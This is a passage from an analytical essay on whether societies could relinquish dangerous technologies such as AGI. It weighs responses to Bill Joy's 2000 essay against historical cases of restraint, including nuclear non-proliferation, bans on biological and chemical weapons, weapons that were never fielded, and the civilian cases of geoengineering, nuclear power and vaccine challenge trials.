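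Kurzweil relied on defence, and he cited computer viruses as an encouraging example. People had feared that viruses would destroy computer networks, but he put the damage at less than 0.1% of the benefits that networks provide. He argued that deadlier replicators would provoke a far more vigorous response. However, programmers have learned to stop viruses by surviving thousands of attacks. Defenders might not get that much practice with a new technology if the first attack could kill millions of people.

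The philosopher Max More was harsher in the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don’t Relinquish, the Future* (2000). The institute, which he helped to found, hoped that technology would let people overcome their biological limits. More thought it absurd to expect six billion people to agree to give up such useful technologies, and put the chance of global relinquishment at practically zero. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none, because responsible people would give up the most powerful tools and leave them to malicious people. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster and concentrate on defences. He also thought it immoral to abandon research that could cure diseases and slow ageing.

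More's first objection would be right if anyone with a laptop could build the technology. Otherwise, he exaggerates how many people need to agree, because a treaty needs the consent only of those who could build the technology, or of their governments.

More's second objection depends on how likely relinquishment is to succeed and how much harm a failed attempt would do. Suppose the risk of human extinction is 30% if nobody attempts relinquishment, which according to Joy is the lowest figure the philosopher John Leslie considered reasonable. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that global relinquishment would cut the risk to 5% and a failed attempt would raise it to 35%. If s is the chance of success, an attempt reduces the overall risk only if 25s > 5(1 − s), which means s must be above 1/6, or about 17%. More believed the chance was near zero, which would make an attempt a mistake.

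The extra five points of risk come from responsible countries stopping while others continue. A treaty could avoid most of that risk by taking effect only when every capable country had joined, if inspectors could detect cheating. If the negotiations failed, everyone would be roughly where they started, so even a small chance of success would make the attempt worthwhile as far as survival is concerned. More's argument is much stronger against unilateral restraint than against a conditional treaty. Such a treaty still wouldn't have satisfied him ethically, because he denied that survival matters more than everything else.

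### The social forces that Joy left out

John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, thought Joy had overlooked most of what slows technology down. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000), they accused him of "tunnel vision" for following each technology to its logical conclusion as if governments, courts, protesters and customers would do nothing in the meantime.

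Brown and Duguid (2001) developed the argument a year later in *Don't Count Society Out*. They recalled a physicist who predicted in 1940 that a nuclear plant the size of a typewriter would power cars. As late as 1974, experts expected the United States to have some 4,000 nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but it had about 100. Technical problems, local opposition, accidents and regulation had slowed nuclear power, although the country had never decided to relinquish it. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable in the late 1990s, until protests and boycotts made companies retreat. StarLink, a modified maize, had earned its maker less than $1 million from licensing, and its contamination of other crops was costing the company hundreds of millions.

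These cases are good evidence that technologies don't advance by their own momentum, and that many small obstacles can have the same effect as a ban. They are weaker evidence that the obstacles will last or arise in time. One supporter of modified crops told the New York Times in 2001 that food biotechnology was dead, but farmers now plant such crops on far more land than they did then. Opposition to nuclear power grew after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, but Joy feared that the first serious accident with a self-replicating technology might be too large to recover from.

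Brown and Duguid answered that anything that replicates depends on its surroundings. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of them, and artificial replicators would at first survive only in controlled environments, which people could shut down. This is a good reason to doubt that a laboratory accident would quickly consume the biosphere. A self-copying AI system would also need computers, electricity and usually a network, all of which people currently control. But Butler's worry about dependence applies here, because people can cut off a system's supplies only if they can do without whatever else uses them.

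They also hoped that Joy's warning would help prove him wrong, as they thought earlier warnings had done. One of their examples was Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth would outrun the food supply. Warnings can prevent what they predict, but Malthus is a poor example, because their longer essay attributes the failure of his prediction to better farming and the smaller families of industrial cities, neither of which shows that people heeded him.

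Brown and Duguid were badly wrong about AI itself. They wrote that computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, language, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. They also cited a conference on humanoid robots at which experts rated the possibility that robots would displace humans at zero on a scale from zero to five. As of late 2026, AI systems converse fluently and can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Brown and Duguid criticised futurists for assuming that the next steps would be easy, but they themselves assumed that the weaknesses of AI at the time would last. This mistake undermines their confidence that society had plenty of time to build new institutions, though not their case for building them.

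### From relinquishment to steering

Joy wrote two manuscripts of a book on the subject. In an interview for Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), he said the first was a wake-up call that people no longer needed. The second was about solutions, and he wasn't satisfied with the ones he had. Asked why investors kept putting money into the fields that worried him, he said they "don't have to pay the bill". The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quotes his conclusion from the same interview, that people should "give the good guys a head start". This was much closer to More's recommendation than to giving up the technologies.

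Joy had abandoned the book by February 2006, when he gave a talk called *What I'm worried about, what I'm excited about*. By then he worked for Kleiner Perkins, a venture-capital firm that had just raised $200 million for defence against pandemics and biological attacks. "We can't pick the future, but we can steer the future," he said, meaning that people can make bad outcomes less likely even if they can't rule them out. This aim is much weaker than relinquishment, and someone who thought AGI inevitable could share it.

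Joy still wanted to limit access to some information. He and Kurzweil, who had disagreed about broad restrictions, had written an article together against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Joy also still believed that more technology could not solve the problem by itself, because attacking is easier than defending against every possible attack.

Joy's newest idea was to make companies insure themselves against the catastrophes they might cause, instead of asking a regulator for approval. A laboratory with a one-in-10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion in damage would have to pay at least $100 million a year, which would make most laboratories reconsider. The scheme fails for extinction because nobody would be left to collect. Joy's essay quotes David Forrest's argument that no developer could bear the cost of destroying the biosphere, so a strict liability rule would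 in theory stop nanotechnology altogether. Compulsory insurance would then amount to a ban and need the same enforcement.

### How Joy's forecasts turned out

Joy's proposal was urgent because he expected dangerous versions of all three technologies within a few decades. Their progress has been very uneven:

| Field | What Joy expected in 2000 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetics | Small groups or individuals able to create a plague | Scientists can rebuild some viruses from published sequences, but there has been no known attack with an engineered plague |
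| Nanotechnology | Machines that assemble products from molecules likely within 20 years | No general-purpose assembler |
| Robotics and AI | An intelligent robot possible by 2030 | AI systems rival experts at many mental tasks, but no robot can build copies of itself unaided |

Joy was most wrong about nanotechnology. He expected molecular electronics to become enormously lucrative by about 2010 and to keep computers improving, but chipmakers mostly went on shrinking silicon transistors. If governments had given up nanotechnology in 2000, they would have lost useful research to avoid a danger that still hasn't appeared. It could still appear, but the claim that there was no time to prepare defences depended on the dates he predicted.

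In biology, the knowledge spread much as Joy feared. No known attack has followed, which may be because an attack also takes skill and equipment, or because very few people want to kill at random. If skill is the obstacle, better tools could remove it, and the record so far is a poor guide to the future.

Joy's forecast for computing was roughly right. He expected machines a million times as powerful as the personal computers of his day by 2030. Those computers could do around a billion calculations a second, and Nvidia's H100 chip of 2022 can do nearly a million billion, although less precisely and at a much higher price. But he wrongly expected that the technology wouldn't need large facilities. Developers train the most capable models in huge data centres, using specialised chips that only a few companies make. In this respect AGI is closer to nuclear weapons than to the technologies Joy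 contrasted with them, and governments could restrict its development more easily than he expected.

A trained model fits Joy's description much better, because it is a file that people can copy. Once its developer publishes it, recalling it would be about as hard as he feared.

Joy's case for restricting knowledge therefore depends heavily on his forecast that knowledge would be the main thing needed to build dangerous technologies. His argument from biological weapons doesn't depend on when a technology arrives, because it is unwise at any time to create something dangerous that an enemy can easily copy. His complaint that investors don't pay for the disasters they risk doesn't depend on timing either.

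### Limiting knowledge or limiting systems

Joy wanted to limit what people try to find out, while current proposals to prevent AGI, such as Aguirre's cap on computation and the treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly limit one class of system. A rule about systems can refer to something measurable, such as the number of chips in a building. To limit knowledge, officials would have to judge which questions are dangerous before anyone knows the answers. A narrow rule can also leave most of medicine, materials science and even AI unrestricted, which weakens the objection that a ban would give up too many benefits.

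The two kinds of limit overlap in AI, because a cap on training also stops researchers from finding out what larger models can do. If a government also restricted research into more efficient training methods to keep them from undermining the cap, it would be adopting Joy's proposal on a smaller scale.

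## How far states have given up weapons

Joy's favourite evidence for relinquishment was the treaties against biological and chemical weapons. Governments have given up weapons to different degrees. Some have promised not to use a weapon but kept a stockpile, others have destroyed the stockpile, and a few have stopped the research. In most cases somebody had already built the weapon, whereas preventing AGI would mean stopping even the first builder.

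### The spread of nuclear weapons

In June 1946, ten months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan to abolish nuclear weapons. According to Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation*, the United States would destroy its bombs, under verification, once an international authority owned and controlled all nuclear materials and activities with military uses, and there were automatic penalties for cheating that no member of the Security Council could veto. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to disarm first and refused to give up its veto, so the plan failed. Soviet scientists had been working on a bomb since 1943 and tested one in August 1949. Better terms might not have helped, because Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever the Americans offered.

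The United States also tried to keep uranium from other countries. The historian Alex Wellerstein describes an attempt during the war to secure the rights to every significant known deposit of the ore. The attempt didn't stop the Soviet Union, which found ore on its own territory and in eastern Europe.

Later efforts did much better at limiting the number of states with nuclear weapons. In the 1960s President Kennedy predicted that there would be about 25 by the 1970s, according to the Taipei Times (2025). There are nine today. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, an essay in Asterisk, points out that almost every other invention of the 1940s, including the jet engine and the microwave oven, has spread worldwide.

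Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who studies technological restraint, counts 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and reports in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that they abandoned most of them. In *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, Bleek (2017) reports that about 31 countries at least explored the idea, 17 launched a programme (16 in another summary of the same paper), and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. So roughly two-thirds of the countries that explored the idea never acquired such weapons, but more than half of those that launched a programme did. Some of the 14 that only explored the idea may never have been close to a decision, so counting all of them as cases of restraint would be generous.

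The main agreement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. According to the Taipei Times (2024), it has 191 members, of which five may keep nuclear weapons and 186 have promised not to develop them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks this by auditing and inspecting nuclear material. *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* compares the early treaty to a white picket fence, because it lacked effective verification and several countries with active weapons programmes hadn't joined. Iraq did join, but ran a secret programme that inspectors uncovered only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Israel, India and Pakistan never joined and built weapons, while North Korea joined but later left and built them.

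Countries that held back had reasons besides the treaty. West Germany and Japan lived under American protection, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to end their programmes. Some prevention has relied on force, and a country that stops because its facilities were bombed hasn't chosen to hold back. Good Morning America reports that President Trump called the 2026 war with Iran necessary to keep Tehran from getting a nuclear weapon.

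South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. It had completed six bombs by 1989, when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. Technicians took the bombs apart in secret and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, but De Klerk told the public about the bombs only in 1993. IAEA inspectors then reconstructed the programme's history by comparing years of production records with the remaining uranium. They concluded that South Africa's declaration was complete, and nothing since has contradicted that finding.

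South Africa's motives were mixed. Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and the government wanted to end its isolation. Some observers suspect that it also didn't want to leave the bombs to a Black majority government. *Reassessing Why States Build or Forgo Nuclear Weapons*, a 2021 study of Pakistan, France, Egypt and South Africa, finds that no single explanation accounts for such decisions. Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up nuclear weapons in the 1990s, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet Union, and Moscow had kept control of the launch codes.

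### Limits on testing and on the largest arsenals

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but they went on testing underground. In 1996 the United Nations adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear test explosions. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia.

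Countries have largely obeyed the treaty, even though it is not yet in force. Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation preparing to run it, told reporters that there had been over 2,000 nuclear tests before the treaty opened for signature and fewer than a dozen since, six of them by North Korea. The rate fell from about 40 a year to fewer than one every two years. A network of more than 300 monitoring stations detected all six North Korean tests, according to the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP, 2026), but inspectors can't visit a suspected site until the treaty is in force. There is still a dispute about explosions too small for the network to detect reliably. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) explains that the dispute is over whether every country keeps to a standard of no nuclear yield at all.

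The treaty only partly restrains development. The established powers had already tested hundreds of designs and could continue developing weapons with computer models. A newcomer does not need tests if its design is simple enough. The United States had not tested the design of the bomb it dropped on Hiroshima, and South Africa never carried out a confirmed test.

Restraint on testing also depends on what rivals do, much as in the assurance game. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing in late 2025. Russia has said it will test if the United States does, and Floyd warned the newspaper Kommersant of a "domino effect". The restraint has lasted about thirty years without a treaty in force, partly because large explosions are easy to detect.

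The limits on the two biggest arsenals have fared worse. The New START treaty capped the United States and Russia each at 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. American officials thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. In September 2025 Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the main limits for another year. Trump called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

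Six days later Russia's foreign minister said his country would stay within the limits as long as the United States did, but no inspectors can check this. American officials want the next agreement to cover China, which refuses to negotiate until the United States and Russia have made cuts. According to Kommersant, by October the United States and Russia had no formal limits or tacit understandings and were not negotiating new ones, for the first time since the 1970s.

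The world had an estimated 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, down from some 70,000 in the mid-1980s, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). Most of the decline came from dismantling retired weapons, and the institute expects the total to start rising soon. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the number available for use has already risen by roughly 130 in a year.

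On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met together for the first time. They promised talks on reducing nuclear risks, but Rotativo's *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026) notes that their declaration contains no dates or procedures. Trump said at the summit that it is very hard to give up nuclear weapons once you have them. The record supports this, since nine of the ten countries that built nuclear weapons still have them.

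### Biological weapons and the Soviet programme

President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States destroyed its stocks over the next few years. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention then banned developing, producing and stockpiling them. It allows research for defensive purposes, so its members gave up the weapons but kept much of the knowledge needed to make them. Because the convention has no inspectors, a country that suspects another of cheating can do little more than complain to the Security Council, where the accused country may have a veto.

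The Soviet Union helped to draft the convention, signed it, and then secretly expanded its own programme. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories whose official purpose was civilian. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on biological weapons for Biopreparat and the armed forces. They developed anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, said that a single factory in Kazakhstan could have produced 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime emergency.

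In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but didn't learn the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and ordered it to stop.

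This is about the worst failure in the history of arms control, and it is awkward for Joy, who admired the Americans for stopping without waiting for anyone else. Their decision may still have been right for them, since they had nuclear weapons and didn't need biological ones. But it didn't persuade the Soviet Union to stop. Alibek said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. If they did assume this, inspectors might have helped even if they caught nobody, because they could have shown the Soviets that the American programme was over.

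Governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it wouldn't catch cheats and would expose the secrets of its companies and its biological defences. No country now admits to having biological weapons, and armies have hardly used them since the Second World War, but nobody outside their governments can verify how many countries have given them up.

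### Chemical weapons

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of poison gas but not its possession, and many countries kept large stocks. Iraq broke the ban repeatedly in the 1980s, gassing Iranian soldiers and its own Kurdish citizens. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 bans developing, making and keeping chemical weapons as well as using them. It also created the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit military sites and commercial chemical plants.

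Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Inspectors oversaw the destruction of all of it, and the United States finished the last of its share in July 2023, more than a decade after the final deadline. No other treaty has eliminated so much of a major weapon under international supervision. It helped that chemical weapons were of little use to the United States and Russia, which gave up most of them. Soldiers with masks and protective suits can survive gas attacks, and both countries could deter their enemies with nuclear weapons.

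But a state may not declare all its weapons. In August 2013 rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in the suburbs of Damascus. Syria joined the convention the next month, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries then removed or destroyed. In April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun, and investigators from the United Nations and the OPCW held the Syrian government responsible. Investigators also blamed it for several attacks with chlorine, which any country may own because industry needs it. After the government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that there might be more than 100 chemical weapons sites in Syria, compared with the 26 that the old government had declared.

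Syria, a poor country in the middle of a civil war, deceived inspectors who had strong legal powers and considerable help from foreign intelligence services. But the inspectors removed most of its chemical weapons, and they had suspected for years that its declaration was incomplete. Governments knew enough to act against Syria if they had wanted to. Russia protected Syria in the Security Council, and air strikes by the United States and its allies in 2017 and 2018 didn't end the weapons programme.

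### Weapons that nobody built or fielded

Weapons that no country ever fielded are a closer precedent for preventing AGI. Maas lists many of them and argues that people underestimate how common such cases are. It is hard to find out why governments lost interest. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which people passed up a technology despite strong incentives to pursue it, but it includes weapons only as plausible examples that nobody on the project has investigated.

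**Radiological weapons**, or "death dust", would scatter radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all studied them and abandoned the idea. A draft treaty to ban them failed, so restraint has held without any agreement or inspection. But the weapons had obvious drawbacks. Radiation usually takes hours or days to disable a soldier, the most intensely radioactive materials decay in storage and endanger the people handling them, and an ordinary nuclear bomb produces fallout anyway.

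**The 10-gigaton bomb** was an idea of the physicist Edward Teller, who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb. Its yield would have been about 670,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb and 200 times that of the largest bomb ever exploded. It would also have been wasteful, because the area a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield. Teller's bomb would have been 1,000 times as powerful as a 10-megaton bomb but would have flattened only about 100 times the area (1,000^(2/3)). A thousand separate 10-megaton bombs would flatten ten times as much as Teller's and be far easier to deliver. Horror at the idea may have played a part in its rejection, but there was good military reason to reject it anyway.

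**Nuclear-powered aircraft** could have stayed in the air for days. The United States spent about $1 billion on them before President Kennedy cancelled the project in 1961. The crew's radiation shielding was extremely heavy, a crash would have scattered radioactive material, and long-range missiles could already strike distant targets.

The United States tested engines for a related weapon, the nuclear-powered cruise missile, on the ground but gave it up in 1964. Maas includes this among his examples of restraint, and for decades it looked successful, but Russia has since built such a missile, the Burevestnik. According to SIPRI, Russia claimed a successful flight of more than 14,000 kilometres in 2025. The United States is also returning to space-based missile defence, another of Maas's examples. It cancelled its Brilliant Pebbles interceptors in 1993, but its planned Golden Dome system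 again includes interceptors in orbit. In both cases the reasons for restraint were specific to a period and weakened when a government faced new threats or saw new possibilities.

The United States used **weather modification** in war from 1967 to 1972, when its aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and Vietnam to lengthen the monsoon and turn enemy supply routes to mud. The flights stopped in 1972, after newspapers had exposed them and four years before governments agreed on a ban, although Maas credits treaties with ending such programmes. The treaty forbids hostile changes to the environment that are widespread, long-lasting or severe. It has held so far, but nobody has had much reason to break it, because seeding adds only a modest amount of rain, which is hard to measure. Several countries still seed clouds for their farmers.

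**Blinding lasers** are the strongest example for people who believe in restraint. They clearly worked by the mid-1990s, when American companies had developed models that could damage eyesight and a Chinese company was offering one for sale. The International Committee of the Red Cross and others campaigned against them, arguing that it is cruel to deliberately blind soldiers for life. In October 1995 governments agreed to ban the use and transfer of lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, and the United States cancelled a laser of its own that month. No army is known to have regularly used blinding lasers since.

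The ban is narrow, however. It doesn't forbid research or possession, it doesn't provide for inspections, and it still lets armies use lasers to dazzle people temporarily or destroy equipment. Armies lose very little by giving up blinding lasers, because they can kill the same soldiers with bullets. The moral objection probably mattered, since armies would otherwise have had no reason to refuse a cheap extra weapon, but it only had to outweigh a small military advantage.

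### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

People who believe in restraint often cite Japan. They say it had more guns than any European country in the late sixteenth century and then gave them up for 250 years. Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, popularised the story in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. Maas treats a Tokugawa firearms ban as fact, and Dafoe told a version in which people forgot how to make guns.

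Historians of Japan have objected to this story almost since Perrin's book came out. The shoguns licensed gunsmiths, restricted where they could work, and made people register their weapons, but they never banned guns in general. Regional lords kept guns in their armouries, samurai practised shooting as a martial art, and farmers used guns to keep boar and deer off their crops. In some areas the villagers had more guns than the local samurai. The historian David Howell describes these rural guns as a familiar farm tool.

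Japanese gun-making stagnated after the shogunate put down a large rebellion in 1638. Japan then had no major war for over two centuries, so neither the shogun nor the lords had much reason to pay for better weapons. When foreign warships arrived in 1853, Japanese guns were mostly matchlocks of an old design. This history fits Dafoe's theory that competition drives military technology even better than his own account of Japan does, because Japan fell behind without anyone having to give guns up. The case is poor evidence that a society can relinquish a technology it wants. The shoguns did keep an existing weapon under tight control for a long time, but only a government with no serious rivals at home or abroad could have done so.

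### Stopping the first builder

The physicist Leo Szilard made the one serious attempt to hold back the research that led to nuclear weapons. Early in 1939, soon after the discovery of nuclear fission, he asked colleagues in several countries not to publish results that might help Germany build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published anyway that spring, but American and British physicists stopped publishing such results in 1940. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that papers on fission had disappeared from the journals, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb. Szilard wanted only to keep the bomb from Germany, and he helped persuade the United States to look into making one.

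The United States began its atomic bomb programme because it feared that Germany would build one first. By the end of 1944, Wellerstein writes, the Americans had learned that the German effort was insubstantial, but they carried on, and officials were already worried about a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. In the assurance game, a state that learns its rival isn't building should stop. The United States didn't, partly because it had already paid for most of the work and was still at war with Japan. Reassurance about one rival may therefore come too late to stop a project, or a new rival may replace the first.

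The arithmetic also explains why a good record on limiting owners can go with a hopeless one on prevention. Suppose that each of the 31 countries in Bleek's count had the same independent chance of never acquiring the bomb:

| Chance that each country abstains | Expected number of builders | Chance that nobody builds |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (the actual rate) | 10 | about 1 in 175,000 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 4% |
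| 98% | 0.6 | 53% |
| 99.7% | 0.1 | 91% |

Even if nine in ten countries had abstained, which most people would call a triumph for non-proliferation, at least one country would almost certainly have built the bomb. Countries don't decide independently, but their influence on one another makes the actual abstention rate look too good. Many held back because a nuclear power protected them, threatened them or controlled what they needed, and no such power existed before the first bomb. We can therefore learn little from the 21 countries that never got a weapon about how the world could have stayed free of nuclear weapons.

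The number of possible builders also matters. In the early 1940s only a few countries could have afforded to build an atomic bomb, while AI development involves "tens of firms and countries", according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024). However, many of those firms could not build AGI alone.

States were presumably very likely to abstain from the weapons that nobody built, because hardly anybody wanted them. Unlike the atomic bomb, none of these weapons promised a decisive advantage over a rival, which many people expect AGI to provide. No country has ever permanently refused to build a weapon it believed to be decisive when it could have been the first to have one. But there have been very few opportunities to refuse, and the only clear one, the atomic bomb, came in the middle of a world war, when the leading country had strong reasons to hurry.

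AGI might endanger its builder from the start, whereas the atomic bomb posed little danger to the country that built it, at least until others had it too. Biological weapons are the closest precedent, since a contagious disease can spread back to the country that released it. This risk gave governments an extra reason to renounce them, but the Soviet Union worked on plague and smallpox weapons anyway.

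Limiting how many countries own a weapon can still be well worth doing. Joseph Nye, a political scientist who worked on non-proliferation in the American government, argued in Project Syndicate's *The Non-Proliferation Problem* that a world with fewer nuclear states is far safer even if nobody can contain the technology completely. Slower spread gave governments time to set up hotlines, inspections and treaties before the next country got the weapons. Governments could use the same approach for AGI only if the first system stayed under its owner's control, because stopping a second country from building one would come too late if the first were already out of control.

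## How far societies have held back civilian technologies

Governments are almost the only buyers of nuclear bombs and nerve gas, so they can often end a weapons programme by cancelling their own orders. A civilian technology can have millions of customers and companies that hope to get rich by selling to them, so it is a better test of whether people can turn down something profitable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which ethical concerns or the risk of harm to other people outweighed the prospect of large gains. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has investigated three: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

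### Geoengineering

The most discussed form of geoengineering would spray fine particles into the stratosphere to reflect a little sunlight and cool the Earth, as large volcanic eruptions do. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) puts the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the benefit to the world at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century. The idea is more than fifty years old, but no country has tried to carry it out.

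The temptation was much smaller for anyone able to act. AI Impacts estimates that a large country acting alone would gain around $10 billion a year, at most 1% of the worldwide benefit. Most of that benefit is also decades away. The estimate assumes that spraying is much less risky than continued warming, an assumption many scientists dispute. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) describes the danger of a "termination shock". If a war or a financial collapse stopped the spraying after several decades, the warming it had masked would arrive very quickly.

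Scientists themselves were the first to hold back research on solar geoengineering. Until 2006 the subject was close to taboo, and they published only one or two papers a year on it. Then Paul Crutzen, who had shared a Nobel Prize for his work on the ozone layer, wrote in favour of research, and by 2009 they were publishing more than 50 papers a year. Resistance then shifted to experiments. Most climate scientists still opposed geoengineering, so public agencies rarely paid for research, and campaigners fought the few outdoor trials proposed. Marcus gives two examples in *Companies are coming up with plans to block out the sun*. In 2021 the Saami people helped stop a project in Sweden to release calcium carbonate dust, and in 2024 residents of Alameda, California, stopped a test that sprayed sea salt from an old aircraft carrier.

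AI Impacts thinks that blocking geoengineering experiments was enough to block deployment, because large countries won't use a technology that nobody has tested outdoors. In *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) points out that the argument against experiments is partly circular. Opponents object that nobody has shown geoengineering to be safe, but that is partly because they have blocked the research. He isn't surprised that countries haven't deployed geoengineering yet, since the costs of warming are still fairly low.

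Members of the UN Convention on Biological Diversity have agreed not to deploy geoengineering on a large scale, but IO+ notes that the agreement does not explicitly cover small commercial tests. In April 2022 a start-up called Make Sunsets released balloons of sulphur dioxide over Baja California, according to Noema's *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat*. Stardust, a much better-funded company, planned its first outdoor tests for as early as April 2026. It has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, as Young (2026) reports in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*.

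The taboo against geoengineering worked on scientists because they need grants and the respect of their colleagues, but a company with private money can manage without either. Scientists are also becoming more open to the idea. In October 2026 more than 250 people met in Reykjavik to discuss intervening in the climate, and Heatmap News' *Geoengineering’s Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026) attributes the new openness to growing despair about limiting warming in other ways. Geoengineering has remained unused for half a century, but for most of that time hardly anyone strongly wanted to use it.

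### Nuclear power

France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear reactors, while neighboring Italy gets none from reactors of its own. Each country made its own decision, and no treaty required either choice.

Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had closed all four of its plants by 1990. A later government planned new ones, but 94% of voters rejected them in 2011, just after the Fukushima accident in Japan. That government had put the cost of giving up nuclear power at more than €50 billion, which AI Impacts converts to €1.8 billion a year. Germany also decided after Fukushima to close its reactors, and shut the last of them in April 2023. According to a study that AI Impacts cites, closing half of them cost $3.4 billion a year in higher operating costs and climate damage, and caused 1,100 extra deaths a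 year from air pollution. The benefit from less nuclear waste and a lower risk of accidents was worth $0.2 billion a year.

Brown and Duguid pointed out that the United States slowed nuclear power without ever deciding to give it up. Protesters stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco, in the early 1960s, and similar local campaigns grew into national organisations. These never won a national ban, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes when a plant was already half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. As of 2023, only two reactors begun since 1978 were complete or nearly complete. Korzekwa adds that building fewer plants gave engineers less practice, so they never learned to build them cheaply.

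Heninger's estimate of the American loss depends on what the reactors would have replaced. He supposes that under better rules nuclear electricity could cost $20 per megawatt-hour less than electricity from coal. Americans use about 4 billion megawatt-hours a year, so moving a fifth of that from coal to nuclear would save $16 billion a year. It would also prevent about 20,000 deaths a year from air pollution. If the reactors replaced natural gas instead, they would save almost no money directly and prevent about 2,000 deaths a year. By 2022 the United States was getting only 20% of its electricity from coal and 40% from gas, so the higher figures would require replacing every coal plant in the country.

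Power companies cannot sell cleaner air, so they had less to gain from fighting the rules than these totals imply. Voters could also reject nuclear power without losing electricity, because they had coal and gas. Even so, Italy has gone without nuclear power for 36 years at considerable expense. Its refusal did not stop France, or China and India, which are building many more reactors. Such refusals also do not always last. Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out plan in 2025, and Italy's government has drafted a law to bring nuclear power back.

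### Vaccine trials that infect volunteers

In an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo and wait to see who falls ill. In a challenge trial, they deliberately expose volunteers to the disease, which requires far fewer people and takes about two months. During the Covid-19 pandemic, 38,000 people from 166 countries offered to take part in one. Researchers ran such a trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines. *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies* (Rosenheck, 2022) describes three major efforts to set up challenge studies in 2020 and 2021.

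AI Impacts' *vaccine challenge trials* (2023) estimates that such trials could have made vaccines available two months sooner. It starts from another group's estimate that the United States lost $10 trillion to $22 trillion and 1.1 million to 1.4 million lives over 25 months of the pandemic. Two months of that loss equals $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion and about 100,000 lives. Worldwide, the loss would be trillions of dollars and at least hundreds of thousands of lives. A second method, which compares American deaths before and after vaccines arrived, estimates that only 20,000 American lives would have been saved, although AI Impacts thinks both methods understate the benefit.

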